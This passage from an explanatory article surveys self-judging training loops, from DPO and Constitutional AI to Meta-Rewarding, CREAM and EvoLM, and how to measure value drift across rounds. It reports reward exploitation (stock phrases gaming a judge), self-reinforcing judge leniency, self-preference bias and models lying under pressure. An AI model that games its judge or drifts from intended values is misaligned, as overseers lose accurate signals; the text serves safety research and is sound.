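# Self-rewarding and self-judging training loops as tests of whether a language model's values stay stable

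## What a self-judging loop is and why it can test value stability

A self-judging loop is a procedure that trains a language model on scores the model itself supplies. The model answers a set of prompts, the same model or a copy of it scores the answers, and developers train the next version on those scores. Each pass is called a round, and the model it produces, called the successor, answers and judges in the next round. Researchers call the model the policy when it answers and the judge when it scores, even when a single network does both.

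Developers build these loops mainly because human scoring is slow and expensive, but researchers can also use them to study how values change when AI trains AI. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, AI companies have in effect conceded that they will have to hand safety work to AI once AI systems start improving themselves. A system that shapes its successor may pass on its inclinations along with its skills, including inclinations nobody intended. In a self-judging loop, a model shapes its successor on a small scale, and an experimenter can measure a value before and after every round. A value here is only a measurable tendency, such as how often a model picks the riskier of two options, and implies nothing about inner experience.

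### Training on preferences

A language model is first trained to predict text from a very large body of writing, which gives it wide knowledge but no particular disposition to use that knowledge well. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A developer wants the model to know about the misconception, but does not want the model to assert it half the time.

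So developers add a further stage, in which they give the model a prompt, sample two answers and ask a person which is better. The two answers and the verdict make a preference pair. This kind of data is popular because people find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one from scratch.

The older way of using the pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers train a second network, the reward model, to score answers so that the ones people preferred tend to score higher. They usually use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that people will prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance, and a gap of 2 gives the higher-scoring answer a chance of about 88%. The language model then produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the language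 model toward high scores.

One restraint applies. Training also subtracts a penalty for straying from the starting model, or reference: a constant β times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for it. The reward model is accurate only on answers resembling those it learned from, and without the penalty the policy can collapse into giving one high-scoring answer to everything. The ideal solution to this trade-off has a simple form:

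$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The new probability of answer *y* on prompt *x* is the reference's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward *r*, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. When β is small, the constraint to stay near the reference is weak, so the probabilities shift a lot.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, starts from the observation that this equation also runs backwards. If the reward determines the best policy, then the policy, compared with its reference, determines the reward up to a term that cancels whenever two answers to the same prompt meet. Developers can therefore drop the separate reward model and train the policy on the pairs directly, by minimising

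$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(s_w - s_l)\big)\big], \qquad s_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)$$

Here *y<sub>w</sub>* is the preferred answer, *y<sub>l</sub>* the rejected one, π<sub>θ</sub> the model in training, σ the S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability, and 𝔼 an average over all pairs. The quantity *s* is how much training has raised an answer's log-probability above its level in the reference model. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the starting model. Pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round count for more.

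Nothing in the formula depends on who chose *y<sub>w</sub>*. A person can do it, and so can a machine.

### From human labels to AI judges

The first case of a machine doing this at scale was Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to make a helpful assistant harmless without human labels on harm. They began with a model that human feedback had trained only to be helpful, so it would explain how to get into a neighbour's wifi. They gave it 182,831 prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. After each answer, they asked the same model to criticise the answer against a written principle and then rewrite it. They repeated this four times per prompt, each time drawing at random from 16 principles, and trained a model on the rewrites.

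Bai and colleagues read samples and found that the first rewrite usually removed most of the harm. They also found that the criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, and that skipping them made little difference for large models. So a model can improve its answers under a written standard while poorly explaining what was wrong with them.

In the next stage, the retrained model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a separate model picked the less harmful one according to a principle. Bai and colleagues combined these choices with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness and trained a reward model on both. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to assistants trained on human harm labels.

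The method still relied on people for the principles, worked examples and every judgment of helpfulness. In its second stage, the judge stayed frozen while the policy changed. Just over a year later, *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) had one model write answers, score them and train on the results over repeated rounds, so the judge changed along with the policy.

Both arrangements are now common practice. Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that its model Claude uses the company's current constitution to produce training data and rank possible responses, all of which can be used to train future versions of Claude. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a translation system in which one pretrained model alternates between actor and judge. In *AudioRSI* (2026), where the model reasons about sound recordings, the judge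 is a copy of the policy that the developers update only occasionally.

Keeping the judge inside the loop can also improve performance. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) compared a policy that wrote and applied its own scoring criteria with an external frontier model, Kimi, doing the same job. Before any training in writing criteria, average task success was 72.26% with the policy as judge and 73.10% with Kimi. After such training, the policy, with only four billion parameters, came out 1.74 points ahead of Kimi, which had received none. These are gains in skill, on tasks where someone can check whether the agent succeeded. The experiments don't show what happens to a tendency that no task checks, such as a taste for risk or leniency toward some kind of harm.

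### Would a flawed value repair itself?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives the optimistic answer in his 2017 essay *Corrigibility*. He calls an agent corrigible, broadly, if it helps its overseers find out whether they built the right system, correct mistakes and stay in control. Agents in general prefer to build successors that share their own preferences, so a distorted copy of human preferences would tend to persist. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share its overseer's preferences. It may know those preferences only roughly, but even rough knowledge includes the fact that the overseer would want the rough version improved. Many slightly wrong starting points therefore lead toward the same good end, and small mistakes along the way do little harm. Christiano calls this region of starting points a basin of attraction.

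Josh Clymer made the idea more concrete in 2025, in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*. Suppose an AI reliably follows instructions on research projects that would take a human expert twelve months. Developers could ask it to build a system they can trust with 24-month projects, then ask that system to build the next one. No generation has to align something vastly smarter than itself. Clymer thinks safely starting this process looks much easier than building a perfectly trustworthy system in one go, but does not think it obvious that developers can do it.

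On a pessimistic view, a flaw in the judge also impairs its ability to find that flaw. Quintin Pope, Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler (2023) give the example of a model with a slight bias against a demographic group that cleans its own training data by removing texts it judges "factually implausible". It removes favourable texts about the group more often than hostile ones. The next model learns from the cleaned data, becomes more biased, and cleans more harshly. The same mechanism would amplify any mild preference, belief or stylistic tendency.

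Jeremy Gillen raises another objection in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025). He accepts that testing and fixing will remove the faults that show up in tests, but not those that appear only under new conditions. Trials on a lake, for example, reveal leaks in a cargo ship but little about how it would handle a storm after ten years of wear. Training against each bad behaviour that somebody notices may also remove the behaviour without removing its cause, which destroys the evidence that the cause is still there. Wei Dai argues in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) that the overseer may be mistaken about what is good, in which case an AI that converges on the overseer's preferences also adopts the mistake.

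A reply to Dai's post argues that a process converges if it removes mistakes faster than it adds them, while a process that only builds on its current best guess takes a random walk. In Christiano's argument, the agent is pulled toward the centre because it aims at something outside itself, namely what the overseer wants. A bare self-judging loop has no overseer, so the judge's verdict is final, and drift in such a loop would not refute Christiano. The loop does test whether a model told to apply a standard really applies it or falls back on its own habits. Christiano's argument needs the model to apply the standard if the agent is to be a trained model.

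There is direct evidence that models favour their own writing when they act as judges, but the size of this bias is disputed. *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) tested six model families and found that models came to favour text in their own style when they refined their writing using their own scores. The writing became more fluent, but translations did not necessarily improve. Larger models were less prone to the bias, and outside feedback reduced it. Recent studies of much stronger models found smaller effects. In *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark with three judges from three companies, the bias was mostly in Google's judge after controlling for quality. When a judge scored output from its own exact model, the panel's average shifted by only about 0.01. *CAREBench* (2026), which covers child safety, found that frontier judges were modestly less likely to rate an answer unacceptable if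 it came from their own model family.

Adding more judges helps only partly. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that averaging reduces the errors that differ from judge to judge but cannot expose an error that all the judges share. Tests on more than 350 language models have found that their errors overlap substantially.

A loop with a small bias can still be unsafe, because it applies the bias again in every round. The equation for the ideal policy shows how. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, a cautious one and a bold one, and the model gives the bold answer 40% of the time. Suppose also that the judge rates the bold answer higher by half of β. One round multiplies the odds of the bold answer by about 1.65, which brings its share to 52%. If the resulting model becomes the reference for the next round and the judge never changes, the share rises to 64%, 75%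 and 83% over the next three rounds. Real training only approximates the ideal policy, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and don't predict how a particular model will change. Even so, a frozen judge with a small, constant bias is enough to turn a minority habit into a dominant one. If the judge's bias toward bold answers grew as the policy became bolder, this could happen faster. If every round instead started again from the original model, with the same frozen judge, the share would stay at 52%.

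### Four outcomes

Suppose an experimenter runs a loop for several rounds and measures how often the model takes the riskier option, beginning at 40%.

The value may hold, staying near 40% within measurement noise. It may return toward a target, as when the experimenter deliberately pushes the model to 60% or down to 20% and further rounds bring it back toward the level the experimenter had named as right. Or it may drift, which means a lasting change that nobody intended. The climb from 40% to 83% is a kind of drift called amplification, in which an existing tendency grows stronger each round.

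The remaining outcome is exploitation, where the judge's score rises but the quality it stands for does not. Constitutional AI gives an early, fairly mild example. Bai and colleagues found that if they trained the policy for too long against its reward model, it began adding stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its replies to most hostile prompts. These phrases presumably scored well without improving the answers. An experimenter who sees only the judge's scores will mistake exploitation for success. Detecting it requires an outside check, meaning information from beyond the loop such as correct answers, human labels or a fixed text. Exploitation can also accompany any of the other outcomes, because those describe how the value changes, not whether the score matches quality.

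Stability is the easiest of these results to misread, because a model's caution can survive ten rounds without the loop reinforcing it. In the equation above, if the judge gives two answers the same reward, their relative probabilities don't change. A value can therefore hold because the judge is indifferent to it, or because the model's candidate answers are all equally cautious, so the judge can't favor the more cautious ones. Yuan and colleagues pair the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt and discard the pair if the scores are equal, so the loop gets no training signal from it. Testing whether the loop reinforces a value requires shifting the value and checking whether the loop restores it.

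To show that a model's values self-correct, an experimenter must fix a target beforehand, disturb the values, and observe a recovery, preferably from both above and below the target. Recovery from one side is weaker evidence because a value that falls from 60% to 40% may simply be falling and may go on to 20%. Setting the target beforehand matters because a loop may settle at a fixed point, a state that a further round leaves unchanged, and that state may be a bad one. For example, a model may always return to excessive caution.

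### What separates a small loop from the next AI generation

In a typical experiment, the successor has the same size and nearly the same abilities as its predecessor, and the predecessor only writes answers and scores them. People worry about a process in which the successor is more capable and the predecessor does more to shape it. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) sketch a programme in which many copies of Agent N work with human researchers to develop alignment methods for the more capable Agent N+1 and estimate how likely it is that Agent N+1 is secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Much of this work consists of judgments on which human reviewers are systematically unreliable, so nobody has an answer key like the one a loop experimenter can hold back for checking.

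An August 2026 study by Anthropic is one intermediate case. AI agents devised training methods against ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception, and the best method also worked on a model 4.5 times larger. Safety benchmarks and a separate behavioural audit measured the results, giving the agents an outside check that a purely self-judging loop lacks.

The small loop resembles Bowkis and colleagues' programme in that the worker and the checker are correlated. They warn that agents with the same weights, data and training will make the same mistakes, so ten results that agree may provide much less evidence than ten independent results would. This correlation is built into a self-judging loop because the same model does the work and checks it. In the small loop, though, an experimenter who discovers that a value drifted over four rounds can delete the model and start again, whereas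 a company that deploys Agent N+1 because of an optimistic assessment may learn of the error only from what the agent then does.

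## How the standard loop works, round by round

Most self-judging loops follow the procedure that Yuan and colleagues ran on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Meta's open model. Later variants change one or two steps, usually to fix a particular fault. Going through the original steps in order shows where a value can enter the training.

### Teaching the first judge

The loop needs a model that can already answer questions and score answers. Yuan and colleagues built one by training Llama 2 on data from Open Assistant, a public dataset of human-written answers that people had ranked. To teach answering, they used 3,200 highly ranked examples.

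To teach the model to score answers, the researchers needed examples with scores and explanations, but the dataset only ranked the answers. They had the newly trained model write a short justification and a score out of five for each ranked answer, and kept an evaluation only when the scores put the answers in the same order as the human ranking. They also discarded some of the 4s because the model gave that score so often. This left 1,630 examples for training the model to judge.

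Human judgment therefore influences the judge through the filter. The model ordered pairs of answers as people had 65.1% of the time before training on these examples and 78.7% of the time afterwards. The wording of the scoring prompt mattered even more. With an alternative prompt that described five levels of quality and asked the model to pick one, the same model's agreement with people fell from 65.1% to 26.6%.

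Yuan and colleagues call this seed model their first iteration. They report three iterations, but only the second and third models were trained on judgments made within the loop, so the best-known self-judging experiment ran for two rounds.

### One round

At the start of each round, Llama 2-Chat 70B, a chat version of the same model, writes new prompts after seeing eight examples. This prompt writer stays fixed, so any change in the answers between rounds must come from the model in training.

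The current model writes four answers to each prompt, with enough randomness to make them differ. It then gives each answer up to five points. The first three are for being relevant, covering a substantial part of the question and dealing usefully with the basics. The fourth is for a clear, well-organised reply from an AI assistant's perspective, and the fifth is for an expert answer tailored to the question. Because the model's score for the same answer can vary, it scores each one three times and the researchers average the results.

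Suppose the four averages are 3.0, 3.67, 4.0 and 4.33. The answers with 4.33 and 3.0 form a preference pair, with the higher-scoring answer preferred and the lower-scoring one rejected. The other two are not used. The next model trains on these pairs with DPO. The seed model's judgments produced 3,964 pairs for training the second model, whose own judgments produced 6,942 for training the third.

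DPO has no information about why an answer won. None of the five points mentions harm, honesty or risk, but if the answer that scored 4.33 is also bolder, training still pushes the model toward boldness. Each round continues from the previous round's model, so a small push in one round carries over into the next.

The researchers used an outside model, Anthropic's Claude 2, to decide when to stop training. Every 200 training steps they saved a copy of the model, and Claude 2 compared that copy's answers on 253 test prompts with the previous copy's. An experimenter who wants to know what a loop does on its own would have to drop this step, or at least report it.

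### What two rounds changed

| | Seed model | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Agreement with human rankings of answer pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length (seed model = 1) | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 60.27% | 59.29% | 57.70% |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 57.51% | 54.51% | 53.13% |
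| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.34% | 69.31% | 69.37% |

The first row shows the main result of Yuan and colleagues, whose model doubled its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 in two rounds. In this benchmark, GPT-4 decides whether a model's answers to 805 prompts beat those from GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written each answer, and also found an improvement.

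The judge improved too, even though the loop gave it no new examples of judging. Yuan and colleagues suggest that scoring an answer means following an instruction, so a model that follows instructions better also judges better. The gain was modest, with two rounds of self-judging adding 3 points of agreement, compared with the 13.6 points that the human-filtered examples had added before the loop began.

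When the researchers sorted the AlpacaEval prompts by topic, they found no improvement in mathematics or logical reasoning. Scores on GSM8K fell slightly in each round. The researchers conclude that the method mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows.

The third row, answer length, is the closest the experiment comes to tracking a tendency. Nobody asked for longer answers, but they grew in both rounds, to 2.3 times their original length. Yuan and colleagues note that judges tend to rate longer answers higher, so length may explain part of the rising win rate. The loop amplified a harmless trait, and the change is visible only because length is so easy to count.

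They ran no safety evaluation, tracked no value such as caution or honesty, and stopped at the third model. They suggested that safety might improve over rounds because a better judge could catch harder cases. But the judge improved at predicting which answers people had ranked higher in a general dataset. It is unclear whether that carries over to recognising harm, since the scoring prompt does not include harm as a criterion.

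### A judge for the judge

The standard loop trains the model on pairs of answers, so its judging improves only as a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) trains judging directly by adding a third role, the meta-judge, in which the model compares its own judgments.

The experiment started from Llama 3 8B and ran for four rounds. In each round, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and judged every answer eleven times. For each prompt, the researchers picked the answer whose eleven scores varied most, where the model's judgments were least consistent. The model then compared the judgments of that answer two at a time, in both orders, and chose the one that applied the scoring rules more accurately. The researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess, and paired the highest-rated judgment with the lowest-rated one. The model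 trained on these pairs of judgments as well as the usual pairs of answers.

The researchers also dealt with the growth in length by grouping answers with nearly the same score into bands and treating them as equals, instead of pairing the best-scoring answer with the worst. Suppose the scores for a prompt run from 3 to 5, and the setting that controls the width of each band is 0.4. Answers above 4.2 are in the top band, and the shortest becomes the preferred answer. Answers below 3.8 are in the bottom band, and the longest becomes the rejected one.

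Both changes helped. On a version of AlpacaEval that adjusts for the advantage of long answers, the win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4% over four rounds. A loop with the length rule but no meta-judge reached 35.5%. Average length rose only from 1,899 to 2,003 characters. A simple human-written rule was enough to keep length nearly steady, but people could write it only because they knew to look for answers getting longer.

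The meta-judge also increasingly favored higher scores. When it compared two judgments with different scores, it preferred the more generous one 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. The judge trained on those preferences, and its average score rose from 4.1 out of 5 to more than 4.7. With so many answers near the top of the scale, the scores were less useful for separating good answers from mediocre ones. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds, and they report that the meta-judge's biases hindered further gains in the third.

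Leniency is probably the clearest early case of an unintended trait reinforcing itself in this kind of loop. The meta-judge's slight preference for generous judgments made the judge more generous, and because one network played all the roles, the next meta-judge was more generous too. The win rate kept rising, so an experimenter watching only the benchmark would have missed the growing leniency.

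### When successive judges disagree

The standard loop labels one answer as better even when two are equally good, and DPO then trains on that label as if it were certain. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is especially harmful for models of around seven billion parameters, whose judgments are noisy. Each round trains on the previous round's noise, and the errors accumulate.

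Their loop differs from the original in one important respect. Models this small did badly when they scored answers by following a judging prompt, and their performance began falling in the first self-judged round. So Wang and colleagues took the score from the model's own probabilities:

$$r_t(x,y) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)$$

Here π<sub>t</sub> is the current model and π<sub>0</sub> the initial one. The score of an answer is how much more likely training has made it, which is the quantity *s* in the DPO formula. This scoring doesn't check the answer against any criteria. It gives higher scores to answers that training has already favoured, so this loop can reinforce itself even more directly than one with a judging prompt.

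CREAM adds a second opinion from the previous round's model. Both models rank the same five answers to a prompt, which gives ten pairs to compare. If the models agree on the order of eight pairs, the consistency rate *C* is 0.8. The method averages this rate over all prompts and uses it to soften the training:

$$\mathcal{L} = C \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y^+ \succ y^-) + (1-C)\cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y^- \succ y^+)$$

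The first term trains the model to prefer its highest-ranked answer, *y*<sup>+</sup>, to its lowest-ranked answer, *y*<sup>−</sup>, and the second trains the opposite preference. Together they push the model toward preferring *y*<sup>+</sup> with probability *C*, whereas ordinary DPO would keep pushing toward certainty. If the two rankings agree on only half the pairs, the training pushes toward no preference.

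Wang and colleagues ran both versions on Llama 3 and measured average accuracy on five tests of reasoning and knowledge:

| Self-judged rounds completed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 80.24 | 80.99 | 80.71 | 79.32 | 75.55 | 68.59 |
| CREAM | 80.24 | 81.72 | 83.37 | 83.65 | 83.08 | 82.73 |

The plain loop improved slightly in the first round but had begun to decline by the second. Its GSM8K accuracy fell from 78.39% to 77.48% over those two rounds, while CREAM raised it to 81.73%. After five rounds the plain loop had lost more than 11 points on average. An experiment that stopped after two rounds, as the original one did, would have shown the small dip but not the much larger drop that followed. Wang and colleagues also prove that the training loss converges in an idealised form of the procedure, but accuracy can fall even when the loss converges.

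Results for the older and weaker Llama 2 were worse. The plain loop dropped from 49.35% to 40.08% in two rounds, and CREAM finished at 50.51%, about a point above where it began. A loop with an external reward model, which also had the correct answers, reached 59.35%. On Llama 3, CREAM slightly outperformed the external reward model. So a model's consistency with its earlier version can be a good substitute for an outside check only when the model is already fairly good.

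Judges can also be consistent without being accurate. After two rounds, successive CREAM judges agreed on 92% of pairs, compared with 46% in the plain loop, but they still picked the better answer no more than about 70% of the time. This matters more for values than for arithmetic. CREAM filters out noise that varies between rounds, but not a steady bias. If the old and new judges both favour the bolder of two answers, *C* is high and CREAM trains that preference at nearly full strength.

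### Letting the model write the criteria

In a loop with a judging prompt, people usually write the criteria and keep them fixed throughout. In *EVOLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026), the model writes the criteria too. Qwen3-8B both answers questions and writes a rubric for each one, a short list of weighted criteria. A smaller frozen judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, scores the answers against the rubric.

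Training alternates between the two skills. For 50 steps the model learns to write answers that score well under its rubrics. For the next 50 it learns to write better rubrics, and a rubric counts as better if it helps the small judge tell a good answer from a bad one. The reward is mostly the gap between the two scores, plus a smaller reward for correct formatting:

$$R = 0.7\,\big(J(q,r,a^+) - J(q,r,a^-)\big) + 0.3\,R_{\text{format}}$$

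Here *J* is the judge's score for an answer to question *q* under rubric *r*, *a*<sup>+</sup> is the answer that counts as good, and *a*<sup>−</sup> is the one that counts as bad.

Over time the rubrics became more concrete. For a question about the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48, the model before training wrote five equally weighted criteria about method, such as using the perimeter formula correctly. After training, it put 80% of the weight on whether the answer is 144. A small judge can check that easily, but if the rubric writer solved the problem incorrectly, the judge would reward wrong answers.

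EvoLM's trained policy averaged 69.3% on twelve benchmarks, against 66.7% for one trained with rubrics from GPT-4.1, a much larger model. A conventional reward model produced the weakest policy, at 59.7%, even though it scored 86.4% on RewardBench 2, a test of picking the better answer, where EvoLM's rubrics scored 46.0%. So a judge's accuracy on a fixed test is a poor guide to how a policy trained against it will turn out.

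The loop's method for choosing the better answer is a problem for anyone interested in values. Its main method, temporal contrast, labels an answer from the current policy as better than one the policy gave 20 to 100 steps earlier. Li and colleagues justify this by saying that the policy improves during training.

Suppose a policy usually tells people with chest pain to see a doctor, and 80 steps later it usually leaves that advice out. The loop labels the newer answer as better. A rubric that gives points for mentioning a doctor scores the older answer higher, so it gets a negative margin. A rubric that gives points for a short, direct reply gets a positive one. The model learns to write the second kind of rubric, and the policy trains on it for the next 50 steps. A loop like this cannot detect drift as an error, because it counts whatever direction the policy moves in as improvement. If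 the policy went back to its earlier advice, the loop would initially treat that as progress too.

Li and colleagues describe two other ways of making pairs that do not depend on time. In one, the model guesses which question an answer was meant for and then answers the guessed question. This new answer may miss the original question, and it counts as the worse of the pair. In the other, an answer written with the rubric in view counts as better than one written without it. The paper is inconsistent about its default configuration. The method description uses all three kinds of pair, but the table of design choices lists temporal contrast alone as the main configuration, with the 69.3% result, and reports 67.8% for all three together.

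None of the twelve benchmarks tests safety. The closest evidence is the safety portion of RewardBench 2, where the small judge using EvoLM's rubrics chose the right answer 43.5% of the time, up from 25.0% before training. The conventional reward model was right 97.3% of the time. A judge that misses more than half of these cases is a weak guard against a policy becoming less safe.

### A ceiling that better judging would not remove

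The plain CREAM baseline collapsed, and *Progress or Regress?* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2024) provides evidence that an accurate judge alone would not keep such loops improving. In its loops, an answer key decided which of a model's answers were correct, so the labels had none of the noise of self-judging. The study trained three models of seven or eight billion parameters on mathematics, coding and common-sense questions, and compared three ways of training on the results.

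Accuracy rose at first, then levelled off or dipped after four or five iterations. The researchers gave the first model up to 64 attempts at each question that it had got wrong and a later model got right. It solved nearly all of them. The loop had added little new ability, and had instead taught the model to pick the right answer first from those it could already produce. Yuan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about their own gains.

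Other abilities declined as accuracy rose, a pattern Wu and colleagues call self-improvement reversal. The models' answers became less varied in wording, in meaning and in the equations they used. The researchers also trained models on GSM8K and tested them on harder algebra problems in five levels of difficulty. Two of the three training methods lowered overall accuracy on these problems. DPO raised it, but mostly on the easy ones, and the gap between the easiest and hardest levels widened.

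In *DIVE*, Qin, Liu and Liu (2025) found the same narrowing over six rounds with Mistral-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, again using an answer key. Accuracy on GSM8K rose by 10 to 12 points and peaked between the fourth and sixth rounds, while variety fell steadily. Sampling 50 answers per question instead of 10 made the narrowing worse. To counter it, they kept the answers from all earlier rounds in the pool, removed the strangest ones, and chose training examples that differed from each other as much as possible. On GSM8K with 50 samples, this raised one measure of variety among correct answers from 0.309 to 0.448 without lowering accuracy.

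As the candidates become more alike, changes in a value over many rounds become harder to interpret. A judge cannot select for a trait that all the candidates share equally, so a taste for risk that climbs for four rounds may level off only because the candidates no longer differ in it. An experimenter therefore needs to measure the variety of the candidates as well as the value itself. The remedy from Qin and colleagues, which they tested only on mathematics, would also change the experiment, because including old answers in the pool keeps exposing the model to its earlier behaviour.

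### Self-judging in working models

It is hard to tell which widely used models train on their own judgments, because a developer can disclose that an AI judge shaped a model without saying which AI it was. Anthropic is unusually direct in stating that Claude's own rankings can help train future versions. How closely this resembles the loop of Yuan and colleagues depends on details such as how much of the training signal comes from other sources.

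Research in 2026 has often kept self-judging but frozen the judge. *Grad2Reward* (2026) uses a frozen copy of the starting policy as the judge, on the grounds that language models are often better at telling good answers from bad ones than at writing good ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) includes a version of the method from Yuan and colleagues as a baseline. In this version, a frozen copy of the base model, Qwen3.5-9B, judges whether each answer is right, one answer at a time. A yes earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0.

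Both designs replace the 2024 method's moving judge with a frozen one, which removes one route for drift. A frozen judge with a steady bias can still move a policy, but it cannot become more lenient as the Meta-Rewarding judge did. Results from a frozen judge are therefore weak evidence of how a moving judge would behave, even when both methods are called self-rewarding.

Developers who train against an AI judge treat drift as a practical problem. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model for Indian languages that wrote 16 answers to each prompt. The judge compared each answer only with its neighbours in a ring, which took 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to cover every pair. Training improved many scores, including a 13.2-point gain on the coding test LiveCodeBench. But when the developers rewarded the shortest reasoning, the model stopped reasoning altogether,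 and they had to switch to a milder length penalty. They chose the version from step 20 "to limit drift", even though the judge scored another version higher, and used it for evaluation and for training other models on its outputs.

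## Setting up the test: what to measure and against what

Yuan and colleagues could see their model's answers getting longer because length is easy to count. Honesty and caution are harder to measure, so an experimenter studying them has to decide before the first round of training which behaviour to measure, what level of it would be right, and which comparison runs could explain a change.

### Choosing a behaviour to count

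To measure a taste for risk, for example, the experimenter can write prompts that each offer a safe option and a gamble, keep them out of training, and count how often the model takes the gamble after every round. The LessWrong post *value dynamics* (2026) describes loops of this kind with two small open models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, which had been given a leaning toward gambles or toward insecure code. In each round the model wrote six answers per prompt, a judge kept two, and the model trained on those.

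Counting how often a model chooses a gamble takes no judgment, but for most values a person or model has to read each answer and score it. That scorer has to stay outside the training loop. If the loop's own judge does the scoring and grows more lenient, the scores will change even when the model's behaviour does not. A frozen model, an outside model or a group of people can do the scoring. For skills, questions with hidden answers provide a similar independent check.

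A model's answers about its values can be a poor guide to its choices, though they are easier to collect. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten frontier models a standard 40-item questionnaire on ten basic values, such as security, benevolence and power. They also had the models choose between courses of action in 3,000 dilemmas drawn from Reddit posts, where each option expressed a different value. The questionnaire scores and the choices correlated at only 0.32, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation for 47 people was 0.41, so the gap is not unique to models. Rewording the prompt changed the questionnaire scores by 9.3% and the choices by 2.5%.

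Models predict their own behaviour poorly. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how often models behaved in ways such as abandoning a correct answer under pushback or lying under pressure, then asked each model to predict its own rates in different situations. The correlation between predicted and measured rates was only 0.04. Showing the models the exact test questions raised it to 0.24, but asking how "capable AI agents in general" would behave on the same questions gave 0.28. The models seem to have a rough idea of how AI assistants behave but little knowledge of themselves in particular. They also predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent.

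These correlations compare situations, not training rounds, so self-descriptions might still track a large change during training, but an experimenter who relies on them would have to show that they do. This affects half of the *value dynamics* project. Its risk measure counts choices, but its insecure-code measure comes from three questions about the model's own coding habits, scored by the frozen base model. A change in that score shows that the model describes its code differently, but the experimenter would need to examine code the model writes to find out whether the code itself has changed.

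The answer format also affects the measured consistency. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared what 24 models said they valued with what they chose in dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick one of two options in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, the value rankings from the two correlated at about 0.2. When it could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions only, the correlation rose to about 0.7. Allowing those answers in the dilemmas as well pushed the correlation to zero or below for many models, because few decisive choices remained.

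If training makes a model more evasive, it can choose an option less often even though the ratio between its choices stays the same. Suppose a model starts with 40 gambles and 60 safe choices in 100 answers. After four rounds, it gives 20 gambles, 30 safe choices and 50 replies of "it depends". The gamble's share of all answers has halved, but its share of decisive answers is still 40%. The experimenter should keep the same format throughout and report both figures.

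### From answers to a drift score

Published measures of value change differ in what they compare. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed models through ordinary training on fixed datasets. They used 550 held-out prompts, 50 on each of eleven topics such as immigration, and sampled five answers to each. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. Averaging over a topic *T* gives the model's value *v*(*T*), a set of three probabilities. The drift magnitude for a stance *s* between two checkpoints *t* and *t′* is the difference:

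$$M_s(t,t') = v_{t'}(T)_s - v_t(T)_s$$

A companion measure, drift time, is the fraction of training steps the model takes to come within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest value. When Bhatia and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on real chatbot conversations, its neutrality on immigration moved 38 percentage points (a drift magnitude of 0.38), with almost all of the change in the first 9% of training (a drift time of 0.09).

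Measuring support, opposition and neutrality separately is useful. After DPO on a popular preference dataset, support on immigration rose by 0.02, opposition rose by 0.10, and neutrality fell by 0.12. Tracking only support would have missed most of this shift.

The formula needs a baseline, and in a loop that should be the model from before the first round. A value that rises by 0.03 in each of ten rounds never makes a striking jump, but ends 0.30 higher. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, compare with the initial model for this reason. In their loop Qwen3-8B repeatedly revises its answers in response to feedback, and nobody retrains it, so what drifts is the answers. They combine four kinds of change into a Goal Drift Index:

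$$\text{GDI} = 0.38\,\Delta_{\text{semantic}} + 0.12\,\Delta_{\text{lexical}} + 0.21\,\Delta_{\text{structural}} + 0.29\,\Delta_{\text{distributional}}$$

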